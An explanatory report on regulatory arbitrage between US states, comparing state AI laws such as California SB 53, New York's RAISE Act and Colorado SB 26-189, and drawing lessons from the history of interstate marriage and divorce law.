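# Regulatory arbitrage under differing state AI laws in the United States

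## What is regulatory arbitrage between states, and which legal rules make it possible?

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the place or form of an activity so that a more favourable law applies, while its substance stays much the same. A standard example is a company that incorporates in a state with more lenient company law but keeps its offices, staff and products where they are. The United States offers many opportunities for this because the fifty states write most of the law on contracts, injuries, companies, families and consumer protection, while people, goods and data cross state lines freely. In recent years, states have also passed artificial intelligence laws that differ in what they require and whom they cover, and no federal statute overrides them. Companies and users therefore have reason to care which state's law applies to an AI system and whether they can change which one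 applies.

The term "regulatory arbitrage" comes from finance. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to discussions of offshore banking in the era of deregulation and finds little agreement on what it now covers. Some writers use it for every kind of legal avoidance, which Murray thinks encourages the belief that all regulation is futile. A narrower meaning is more useful here. In ordinary arbitrage, a trader buys a good where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, asks what changes when regulation causes the price difference, and places regulatory arbitrage in the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment.

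Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, borrows an example from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer in which a company that would be cheapest to run as a Delaware corporation incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. This is rational as long as the tax saved exceeds the extra cost of running the company that way. Pollman also separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels in one place. Uber's treatment of its drivers as contractors instead of employees is categorical. Arbitrage between states is jurisdictional, though a company can do both.

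### Four ways to change the governing law

The most obvious form of regulatory arbitrage is to move the person or the firm to another state. A retired couple who leave New Jersey for Florida stop paying state income tax. A company can move on paper by changing the state where it is chartered, without relocating any employees.

People and companies can often avoid a law by moving the activity it regulates. A Massachusetts resident who buys a television in New Hampshire pays no sales tax at the store, although Massachusetts charges a "use tax" on goods that residents bring home. A state can therefore sometimes apply its law to a resident even when the purchase happens elsewhere. Companies can also move activities between countries. Pollman recounts that Amazon took its drone research to the Canadian border and the United Kingdom when American rules on test flights were restrictive and permits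 were slow.

People can choose a state's law by contract without traveling there. Anyone who accepts a streaming service's terms has probably agreed that the law of a distant state will govern disputes. Contracts on more intimate matters can do the same. In *The brave new world of choice of law* (Truth on the Market, 2010), the business law scholar Larry Ribstein pointed to an international surrogacy agency whose clients agreed to arbitrate disputes under California law.

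Finally, a party can choose the court, which lawyers call forum shopping. A driver injured by an out-of-state truck may be able to sue at home or in the state where the trucking company is headquartered, and a good lawyer will compare filing deadlines and juries before deciding.

Businesses combine these moves. In an example from Vanderbilt Law School's *New book by Erin O'Hara & Larry Ribstein explores law*, a shipping company headquartered in Virginia incorporates in Delaware, registers its ships in the Cook Islands, banks in the Cayman Islands, puts its employment contracts under Virginia law and sends customer disputes to the United Kingdom.

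A contract clause can select one body of law and leave everything else unchanged, but a company that physically relocates takes on the new state's taxes, courts, workforce and schools along with the rule that prompted the move. Pollman calls this bundling and treats it as a main reason why there is not more arbitrage. Technology companies, for example, stay in the San Francisco Bay Area despite its taxes and costs because the talent and investors are there, and because California's labour law makes it easy for employees to change jobs and take their knowledge with them.

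### The rules that open and close these routes

**State lawmaking power.** The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. A state therefore needs no special grant of authority to legislate on health, safety or commerce within its borders, so laws normally differ between states. One limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Challengers often invoke it against extraterritorial regulation, meaning state laws that control conduct outside the state.

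When a dispute has links to several states, the court uses its own state's choice-of-law rules to decide whose law applies. Some states look to the place of the injury, others to the state with the closest connection or the strongest interest. The Constitution limits these choices only loosely. In *Allstate Insurance v. Hague* (1981), the Supreme Court required enough contact between the state and the dispute that applying its law is neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair. Courts usually respect a contract clause that names the governing law, within limits. For companies, they follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the chartering state governs relations among directors, officers and shareholders. Delaware's appeal to companies based elsewhere depends on this doctrine, because a company in Ohio would gain little from a Delaware charter if Ohio's courts applied Ohio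 company law to it anyway.

**Personal jurisdiction** is a court's power to bind a particular defendant. A company can be sued on any claim in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered. In other states, the claim generally must be connected to the company's own dealings with the state, an idea that goes back to the "minimum contacts" test of *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). Jurisdiction is separate from choice of law, so a Texas court may have power over a defendant and still decide the case under Ohio law.

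The **Full Faith and Credit Clause** in Article IV of the Constitution requires each state to honour the public acts, records and court judgments of the others. The duty is strong for judgments, so a creditor who wins in Illinois can collect in Texas even if Texas law would have rejected the claim. The Supreme Court explained in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that the duty is weaker for statutes, and a court with sufficient links to a dispute may normally apply its own state's statute instead. Anyone engaged in arbitrage can therefore rely on a favourable law in other states much more safely once a court has applied it in a judgment.

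Under the **public-policy exception**, a court may refuse to apply another state's law, or to recognise a status created there, if it offends the basic policy of the court's own state. The exception particularly threatens contract clauses. Even if a contract says that Nevada law governs, a court elsewhere can decline to enforce a term that its own state forbids. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court held that there is no general exception of this kind for judgments.

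**Preemption.** The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which ends arbitrage between them on that subject. It can also use floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. A floor narrows the gap between the strictest and most lenient states but does not close it.

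### Does exit improve the law?

Economists have long argued about whether this movement is good or bad. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, considered how governments decide what public goods, such as policing and parks, to supply. People have an incentive to understate how much they want these goods, in the hope that others will pay, so a government cannot easily learn what to supply. Tiebout argued that at the local level, people reveal their preferences by moving. A family that cares about schools, for example, picks a town that spends on them. If lifeguards' wages rise and a beach town raises taxes to cover them, residents who never swim will ask whether living there is still worth the taxes.

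Tiebout's result depends on strong assumptions. Residents can move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from, and live on dividends, so they need not live near a job. Each community has an optimal size and tries to reach it, and its services neither help nor harm its neighbours. Tiebout knew that reality departs from these assumptions. He wrote that the argument applies "with less force" to state governments and that serious spillovers may call for some form of integration. The model also concerns taxes and spending, so applying it to regulation extends it. For rules about products, the assumption of no spillovers is probably the weakest, because a product made in a lenient state can hurt people in a strict one.

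The test case was company law, which lets a corporation take its charter from any state and do business in all the others. Charters bring revenue to the state that grants them. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes the pessimistic view that states competed for this revenue by relaxing their rules, and that Delaware won with the rules managers liked best. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic version of this argument in 1974 and called for federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose charter let managers exploit them, so managers who need capital have reason to choose good law.

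Romano's study of how company-law reforms spread across the states gives the optimists some support. She found that innovations come from several sources and that a period of experiment tends to produce a wording which the vast majority of states adopt. This is evidence that states learn, though it leaves open whether they learn to serve shareholders or managers. The competition also continues. Delaware amended its company law through SB 21 in 2025, after Tesla and some other companies had moved their charters elsewhere, and in November 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog was listing news of Texas courts beginning to define the consequences of reincorporation. Winter's defence has a limit outside company law, however. Shareholders can pay less for shares in a company governed by bad rules, but bystanders and job applicants rejected by a computer program get no such compensation.

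Erin O'Hara and Ribstein (2000) extended the argument beyond corporations, analyzing choice-of-law rules for contracts, companies, marriage and torts within one framework. Their book *The Law Market* (2009) treats marriage, surrogacy, living wills, franchising and corporate governance as parts of a single market in which people shop for law. *Corporations and the Market for Law* (2008), which the pair published as O'Connor and Ribstein, argues that theories of corporate competition are incomplete if they leave out this broader market.

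Regulatory arbitrage works partly through politics. According to *Legal Process for Fostering Innovation*, when a firm leaves a state or might leave, it alarms the suppliers, customers, lawyers and workers who would lose by its departure. They then oppose the regulation's supporters in state politics. Legislators feel this pressure even if few firms leave, so the effect is hard to measure by counting relocations.

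According to Vanderbilt Law School, O'Hara concedes that a law market limits the ability of any one government to "enforce regulations and protect people from harmful activities". The book proposes simple rules for enforcing contractual choice of law, meant to keep the benefits of a law market while reducing its social costs, according to Truth on the Market's *The Law Market* (2009). Critics worry that states would then write laws to please powerful manufacturers and sellers. The rules seem strongest for contracts between two companies with lawyers. They seem weaker for consumers who never read the choice-of-law clause, and they offer little to people who signed no contract.

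### When the strict state sets the standard

Competition can also push standards up. David Vogel, a political scientist, named this the "California effect" in the 1990s. A firm that wants to sell in a large, strict market must meet its standards. Once the firm has paid to do so, it often finds it cheaper to make one version of the product than two. It may even lobby for the strict rule at home, to burden rivals that have not yet adjusted.

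According to Vogel and Kagan, the California effect is more likely when the strict market is large, its rules are much stricter than those elsewhere, and compliance costs little compared with the value of access. The rule must usually also concern the product rather than how it is made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gives the example of steel, which looks and performs the same whether or not the furnace had expensive emission controls. A buyer's state can turn away a polluting car much more easily than a clean car made in a polluting plant. Cars are therefore a natural place to look for the effect, and *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with it in developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with tighter emission standards.

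*Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), a study of the European Union's influence on world markets, argues that market size alone does not give a regulator such influence. The regulator must also be able and willing to enforce strict rules, and must aim them at targets that cannot move, which mostly describes consumers but not capital. Even then, the rules influence only firms that want access to the market. European rules on scrapping old cars changed the practice of Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold heavily in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost nothing there.

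Whether the Delaware or the California outcome occurs depends on whether the regulated party can leave the state without losing its customers there. That in turn depends on what makes a company subject to the state's law.

| What triggers the law | Example | Can the firm leave and keep the customers? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of charter | Duties of directors | Yes, by filing papers | States compete for charters |
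| Place of production | Factory emissions | Yes, if moving is affordable | Some pressure to relax the rule |
| Place of the customer, one version for all | Car designs too costly to vary | No | The strict rule spreads |
| Place of the customer, versions easy to vary | Sales tax | No | The strict rule stops at the border |

The freedom to leave a state, in the second row, is likely to produce less arbitrage than one might think, because a firm gains from moving only if the saving exceeds the cost of the move. Vogel and Kagan's survey of research on environmental regulation found that strict rules had little effect on where firms located, since compliance was a modest part of their costs.

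As the last row shows, a firm that cannot escape a strict state's law may still confine its compliance to that state. Bradford calls the opposite case non-divisibility, where it is legally, technically or economically impractical to keep different standards in different markets. If a firm can separate its customers cheaply, the strict state's law protects only that state's residents.

In marriage and surrogacy, couples themselves travel to states with more favourable laws. They usually return home, so what they gain depends on whether their home state recognises the marriage, contract or parentage. Full faith and credit and the public-policy exception therefore matter more in these cases than market size.

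Arguments about state AI laws often fail to distinguish these situations. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, supports a federal moratorium on new state AI rules. It warns that state rules may divert investment to friendlier places and that conflicting rules make compliance costly for companies operating nationwide. Both warnings can be true, but they apply to different kinds of law. A developer that moves its laboratory out of California but still serves Californians escapes the state's rules that apply to the laboratory, but must still comply with those that apply to the service.

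## How do state AI laws differ, and what brings a company under each of them?

State AI laws apply mainly to developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them on or for other people. A laboratory that trains a model and sells access to it is a developer, while a landlord who buys software to screen tenants is a deployer. Some statutes target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and identify them by how much computation they used in training.

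Most of these laws apply based on the size of the model, whether the company does business in the state, or the location of the person using or affected by the AI. Almost none depend on where the company has its headquarters.

| Law | What brings a company under it | Main duty | Enforcer and penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans and model reports; report serious incidents | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Only by employees, under the whistleblower rules |
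| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same, plus a state filing and a share of the regulator's costs | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Training a frontier model; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | Whistleblower protections for employees |
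| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Doing business in Colorado and making or using software that influences decisions on jobs, housing, credit and the like | Notice, explanation, human review | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation under the state's Consumer Protection Act | No new right; discrimination suits under older law remain |
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Doing business in Texas, offering a product that Texans use, or developing or deploying AI there | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime | Attorney general; $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 per incurable one | No |
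| Utah AI Policy Act (2024, amended 2025) | Using generative AI to deal with a consumer in a transaction | Disclose the AI if the consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must disclose it in high-risk dealings | Division of Consumer Protection; up to $2,500 per violation | None created |
| Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Employing at least one person in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year | No AI with a discriminatory effect on workers; tell them about its use | State human rights agencies; damages and back pay | Yes, after a complaint to the state |
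| Minnesota HF 1606 (text introduced in 2025) | Letting users in Minnesota run a "nudification" tool, which makes fake nude images of real people | Block the function | Attorney general; up to $500,000 per unlawful use | Yes, by the person depicted |
| California SB 243 (as enacted in 2025) | Offering a companion chatbot to a user in California | Disclose the AI; follow a suicide protocol; extra safeguards for minors | Courts, in private suits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Yes |

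### The laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same test. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a rich company cannot avoid that category by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. It could avoid both categories by keeping its models under the computing threshold, which would not require leaving California.

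Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack.

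The main penalty clauses in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, cover fewer companies than the duties do. Under these clauses, the attorney general can seek fines only from a large frontier developer. A start-up with little revenue that trains a huge model with investors' money must report an incident, but faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

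The two states differ more on geography. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying includes making a model available to others. The act would still cover a laboratory that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey if New Yorkers used its model. SB 53 has no such clause. Read literally, it covers developers anywhere, so its geographic limits have to come from general principles of statutory interpretation and the Constitution.

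Governor Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's by adopting California's revenue test and cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still goes further in some ways. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and, if privately held, list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. But the final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

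Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit and framework duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

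### Colorado's repeal and replacement

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws but replaced it before it took effect. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Its start date was delayed from February to June 30, 2026, while industry criticised the law and a federal lawsuit challenged it. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, the Senate gave final approval by 34 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains.

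The remaining provisions mostly give rights to the person affected by a decision. Suppose someone applies to rent a flat in Denver, and the landlord uses software that scores applicants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord must give notice of the software and can do so through a prominent public posting. If the landlord rejects the applicant, the landlord must explain the decision and the software's part in it within thirty days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision. The software's developer must give the landlord documentation on its training data, limits and proper use.

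The act protects anyone, including a renter who lives in another state, whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a business operating there. It also protects Colorado residents who apply for jobs, and it does not say the job must be in the state. A Texas company that does business in Colorado and turns down a Boulder resident for a job in Dallas therefore seems to owe that person an explanation, though a court might read the clause more narrowly.

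Relabelling a product is a better way to avoid the act than relocating. The act excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content, as long as nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore stay outside the act partly by writing a contract term, which is close to what Pollman calls categorical arbitrage. A landlord who configures the same chatbot to rank tenants would lose the exclusion.

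One provision favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. Health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt, but only if they operate from a location in Colorado. An out-of-state telehealth company could therefore have duties to Colorado patients that a Denver clinic using the same software does not.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work, enough to fund 0.4 of a full-time position. On that budget, the attorney general seems unlikely to routinely police every business in the state.

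Much of the detail depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The attorney general's department published a draft in August and revised it in early October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between final rules and the start of the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the old act could also delay the new one. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated January 1 as the deadline.

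California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, start the same day. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, they apply only to businesses that are large enough, or handle enough personal data, to fall under that law. They also cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's test is easier to meet, because a score that influences a human decision can be enough.

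### Laws that follow the consumer, the worker or the user

Texas's AI law covers about as many companies as Colorado's but requires much less of them. HB 149 applies to anyone whose product Texans use, but for private companies it mostly prohibits a few harmful purposes. Unequal results alone do not prove intent under the act, so an employer does not violate it just because its hiring tool rejects more women than men. Illinois's HB 3773, by contrast, amends the state's Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. Rejected applicants can eventually take their case to court. The law's duties fall on the employer, wherever the software vendor is based.

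Utah's duty to disclose AI use applies only in conversation with a consumer. A shop does not have to volunteer that its chatbot is AI, but it may not hide this from a customer who clearly asks. Minnesota's HF 1606 also depends on the user's location. The operator of a nudification site cannot easily avoid the law by moving to another state, because it would still have to block users in Minnesota or turn the function off for everyone.

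Some states also impose duties on chatbot operators. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Colorado's HB 26-1263, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages and protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Because SB 243 lets injured users sue, it may still concern a small operator with too few assets to interest a state regulator.

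### Do the laws conflict?

Business groups and the federal government often describe state AI laws as a patchwork. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, reports that President Trump's executive order on the subject warned of fifty different regimes. Only three state laws cover frontier safety, and descriptions of them differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, place the Illinois act in "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". Both can be right, because some differences between laws affect a company much more than others.

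**Duties that add up** are separate tasks that don't interfere with each other, but each costs money, and every further state can add another. New York requires an ownership filing, Illinois requires an audit, and California requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a large developer uses internally. The statutes do little to reduce the duplication. California and New York both allow their regulators to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but not with another state's rule. Chatbot operators similarly owe one yearly report to Colorado's attorney general and, from July 2027, another to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

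**Duties where the strictest satisfies all** are easier to comply with. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone dies as a result. California gives the developer fifteen days to report the incident. New York gives seventy-two hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Illinois also set seventy-two hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. A company that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. California and New York require the same four items in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. The filing duty is still cumulative, because the company has to send the report to each state.

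California requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten, so a framework written for New York should satisfy both states. For automated decisions, California generally gives people a right to opt out, but a business does not have to offer this if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. A well-designed appeal could also satisfy Colorado's review requirement.

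**True conflicts** arise when obeying one law means breaking another. For example, two state laws would conflict if one required employers to record applicants' race to test software for bias and the other forbade recording it for the same applicants. The complaints about Colorado are weaker than they sound. Crenshaw's objection that the state's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily" from other frameworks is about cost. Other business groups raised a "potential conflict with existing laws", in the words of Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, but SB 26-189 already makes an exception where federal law prohibits a disclosure, and it accepts federal credit notices that contain the required information.

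Four pairs of duties look most likely to collide:

- **Publishing and secrecy.** California and New York require developers to publish safety documents that another state's law might protect. Both allow redactions needed to comply with "any federal or state law", and Colorado has a comparable exception.
- **Keeping and deleting records.** Colorado requires deployers to keep records of decisions for three years, while California's privacy law lets consumers ask businesses to delete their data. The California law exempts data that a business needs to meet a legal obligation.
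- **Estimating age and protecting biometrics.** A chatbot operator could estimate age by scanning faces, and Illinois restricts the collection of face scans without consent. The operator can obtain consent or use another method.
- **Preventing unequal results and avoiding intentional discrimination.** An employer that adjusts its software to avoid a discriminatory effect in Illinois might, if it treats applicants differently by race, be accused of intentional discrimination in Texas.

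The tension between the Illinois and Texas statutes is the most serious. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. The city feared a lawsuit over unequal effects, but the Court held that this fear did not justify a race-based decision without strong evidence that the city would lose. An employer using AI could face the same difficulty. It can still comply with both statutes, though, because it has other options, such as dropping the tool or removing a question that does not help predict job performance. Federal employment law contains the same tension because it prohibits both kinds of discrimination, so the tension would remain even if every state had the same AI statute.

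This evidence shows no true conflict between these state laws. Regulations could create one more easily than the statutes themselves. Colorado's attorney general can define what counts as materially influencing a decision, and New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements. If New York required publication of something another state made secret, whether the laws conflicted could depend on New York's exception for redactions, which is written for the developer's safety documents and may not cover what the office adds later.

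## What happened when couples crossed state lines to marry or divorce?

American marriage law has produced true conflicts, which state AI laws have not yet done. In 1876 a North Carolina judge tried two interracial couples for fornication, meaning sex between unmarried people. Both couples had married lawfully in South Carolina. Isaac and Mag Kennedy lived in North Carolina and had crossed the border to escape its ban on interracial marriage. Pink and Sarah Ross had their legal home in South Carolina when they married and moved to North Carolina afterwards. North Carolina's supreme court upheld the Kennedys' convictions, reasoning that the ban would be useless if a couple could avoid it by "merely stepping over an imaginary line". It accepted the Rosses' marriage out of respect for a sister state, although the judges called such marriages revolting.

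### The place-of-celebration rule and its exceptions

Grossman, in *Resurrecting Comity* (2005), uses the history of interstate marriage and divorce to show how states lived with different marriage laws for more than a century. The general rule was that every state treated a marriage as valid or void according to the law of the place where it was celebrated. Courts followed this place-of-celebration rule out of comity, the courtesy that one government extends to another's laws, and did not think the Full Faith and Credit Clause compelled them to. A clerk who issues a marriage licence is not deciding a lawsuit, so other states have no court judgment to honour, only the statute that allowed the marriage.

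The rule had two main exceptions. Courts refused to recognise polygamous marriages and marriages between very close relatives, wherever the couple had married. Under the public-policy exception, they also refused to recognise a marriage if their own legislature had clearly declared that kind of marriage void even when made elsewhere. For many courts, a ban on such marriages within the state was not clear enough, and some required a statute that dealt expressly with out-of-state marriages. Arizona's 1939 code voided interracial marriages but had no provision refusing to recognise those from other states.

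Couples who left a state to evade its marriage laws often succeeded. In *Medway v. Needham* (1819), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the marriage of an interracial couple who had gone to Rhode Island to avoid Massachusetts law and then come straight home. As late as 1981, Kansas recognised the marriage of first cousins who had left the state to marry. Courts also recognised some marriages only for certain purposes, so a judge who would not let a couple live together as spouses in the state might still let the widow inherit.

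Strict states tried to stop residents from avoiding their marriage bans by passing marriage evasion laws, which void marriages that residents make elsewhere to escape a ban at home. In 1912 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, proposed a common version, the Uniform Marriage Evasion Act. Only Illinois, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Vermont and Wisconsin adopted it, and the Conference withdrew it in 1943. Even fewer states adopted the Conference's other acts on marriage and divorce: three adopted its 1907 act on annulment and divorce, two its 1911 act on marriage licences, and one its 1950 act on licence applications.

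The evasion act probably failed because lenient states that adopted it would have had to turn away paying visitors to enforce a policy they did not share. Massachusetts's version barred non-residents from marrying there if their home state would treat the marriage as void. The act also voided evasive marriages by a state's own residents, but a strict state could do that without help from other states, and about a dozen states outside the five did so by 1931.

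Marriage laws became nearly uniform by about 1995, without a uniform act. Grossman credits the decline of eugenics, changing views of childhood that led states to raise their minimum marriage ages, and *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage.

### Six weeks in Nevada

A divorce obtained in another state carried more legal weight than a marriage performed there, because a divorce is a court judgment. It also took longer to get, since states required people to live there before divorcing but rarely before marrying.

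Demand for out-of-state divorces came from states such as New York, where adultery was the only ground for divorce for nearly two centuries. An unhappy New Yorker could stage the evidence. A husband would take a hotel room, and a photographer would burst in to find him with a partly undressed woman hired for the purpose, usually for $50. Richer people could go to another state for a divorce instead. *If You Grant It, They Will Come* (Higdon, 2022) traces this "migratory divorce" through more than a dozen states.

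Indiana was an early favourite for divorce because its judges could grant one for any cause they thought reasonable and accepted the plaintiff's sworn statement as evidence of residence. From 1867 to 1871 it led the country in divorcing people who had married in other states. Legislators, embarrassed by this reputation, raised the residence requirement to two years in 1873, and by 1881 Indiana had dropped to seventh. Utah and the Dakotas went through the same cycle.

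Nevada went the other way. Its short residence rule began as a way to let newly arrived miners vote.

| Year | Nevada's residence rule | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Six months | A mobile mining population |
| 1913 | One year, if the other spouse lived elsewhere | Reformers' march on the state capitol |
| 1915 | Six months again | Voters had removed the governor and several legislators |
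| 1927 | Three months | Competition from Mexico and France |
| 1931 | Six weeks | Idaho and Arkansas moving to three months |

Nevada granted 2,609 divorces in 1930 and 5,260 in 1931. Estimates of what the divorce trade brought the state ranged from $1 million to $5 million a year, shared among lawyers, hotels, shops and, from 1931, legal casinos. Other states wanted some of this business, and when Florida cut its residency requirement to three months in 1935, the bill's sponsor argued that "we might as well invite them to Florida to spend the money". Alabama went further in 1945 by waiving its waiting period when both spouses accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 1960 Nevada granted 9,274 divorces and Alabama granted more than 17,000, many of them to people whose lawyers had lied about where they lived.

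Lenient states competed for visitors who wanted to marry or divorce, much as states competed for corporate charters. But a Nevada divorce decree was of little use to a New Yorker if New York could ignore it.

### Domicile becomes the point of attack

The Full Faith and Credit Clause protects a judgment only if the court that issued it had jurisdiction. For divorce, jurisdiction depended on domicile, the place where a person lives and intends to remain. Anyone who wanted to undo a Nevada divorce therefore had reason to argue that the spouse who obtained it had never been domiciled there.

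The Supreme Court repeatedly changed its mind about how far this argument could go. In *Andrews v. Andrews* (1903), a Massachusetts man had lived in South Dakota long enough to satisfy its residence rule, got a divorce, then returned home and remarried. When he died, two women claimed to be his widow. The Court let Massachusetts disregard the divorce because he had always meant to return. *Haddock v. Haddock* (1906) went further. A husband had truly settled in Connecticut and divorced his wife there, but the Court held that New York, where she still lived, could treat the couple as still married even though the divorce was valid in Connecticut.

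The leading case began in May 1940, when O. B. Williams and Lillie Hendrix, each married to someone else, left North Carolina for Las Vegas. They stayed in a motel for about six weeks, filed for divorce, married each other and went home. North Carolina prosecuted them for bigamous cohabitation. In *Williams v. North Carolina* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Haddock* and reversed the convictions. It held that a state had to honour a divorce granted by the state where one spouse was domiciled, even if the spouse at home had never appeared in the case. North Carolina had not argued that the couple's Nevada domicile was a sham, so the Court assumed it was real.

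North Carolina then tried them again on that point. The jury found that they had never acquired a domicile in Nevada, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new convictions in *Williams v. North Carolina* (1945). It held that Nevada's finding of domicile deserved respect but did not bind a state that had taken no part in the Nevada case. The two rulings were consistent, but together they meant that a divorce could be valid in Nevada and still lead to prison in North Carolina. Travellers could not be sure whether it would until a jury had considered what they intended several years before.

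*Sherrer v. Sherrer* (1948) removed much of that risk for couples who cooperated. Margaret Sherrer left Massachusetts for Florida, waited the required ninety days and filed for divorce. Her husband appeared through a lawyer and denied that she lived there, but the Florida court found that she did. She remarried and soon returned to Massachusetts, where her first husband challenged the divorce. The Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not reopen the question of domicile, because he had taken part in the Florida case and had a full chance to contest her domicile there.

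After *Sherrer*, a couple who both wanted a divorce could easily get one in another state. One spouse travelled there, the other hired a local lawyer to appear, and neither could normally challenge the traveller's domicile later. A spouse who did not appear at all, in person or through a lawyer, kept the right to challenge it. The rule therefore protected spouses who had not consented better than it protected the strict state's policy, which couples could evade if both spouses were willing.

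A spouse who got a divorce in another state could still owe support. Gertrude Estin had a New York court order for support when her husband moved to Nevada, divorced her and stopped paying. In *Estin v. Estin* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Nevada decree ended the marriage but not her right to support, because she had stayed in New York and Nevada had no jurisdiction over her. Lawyers call this divisible divorce.

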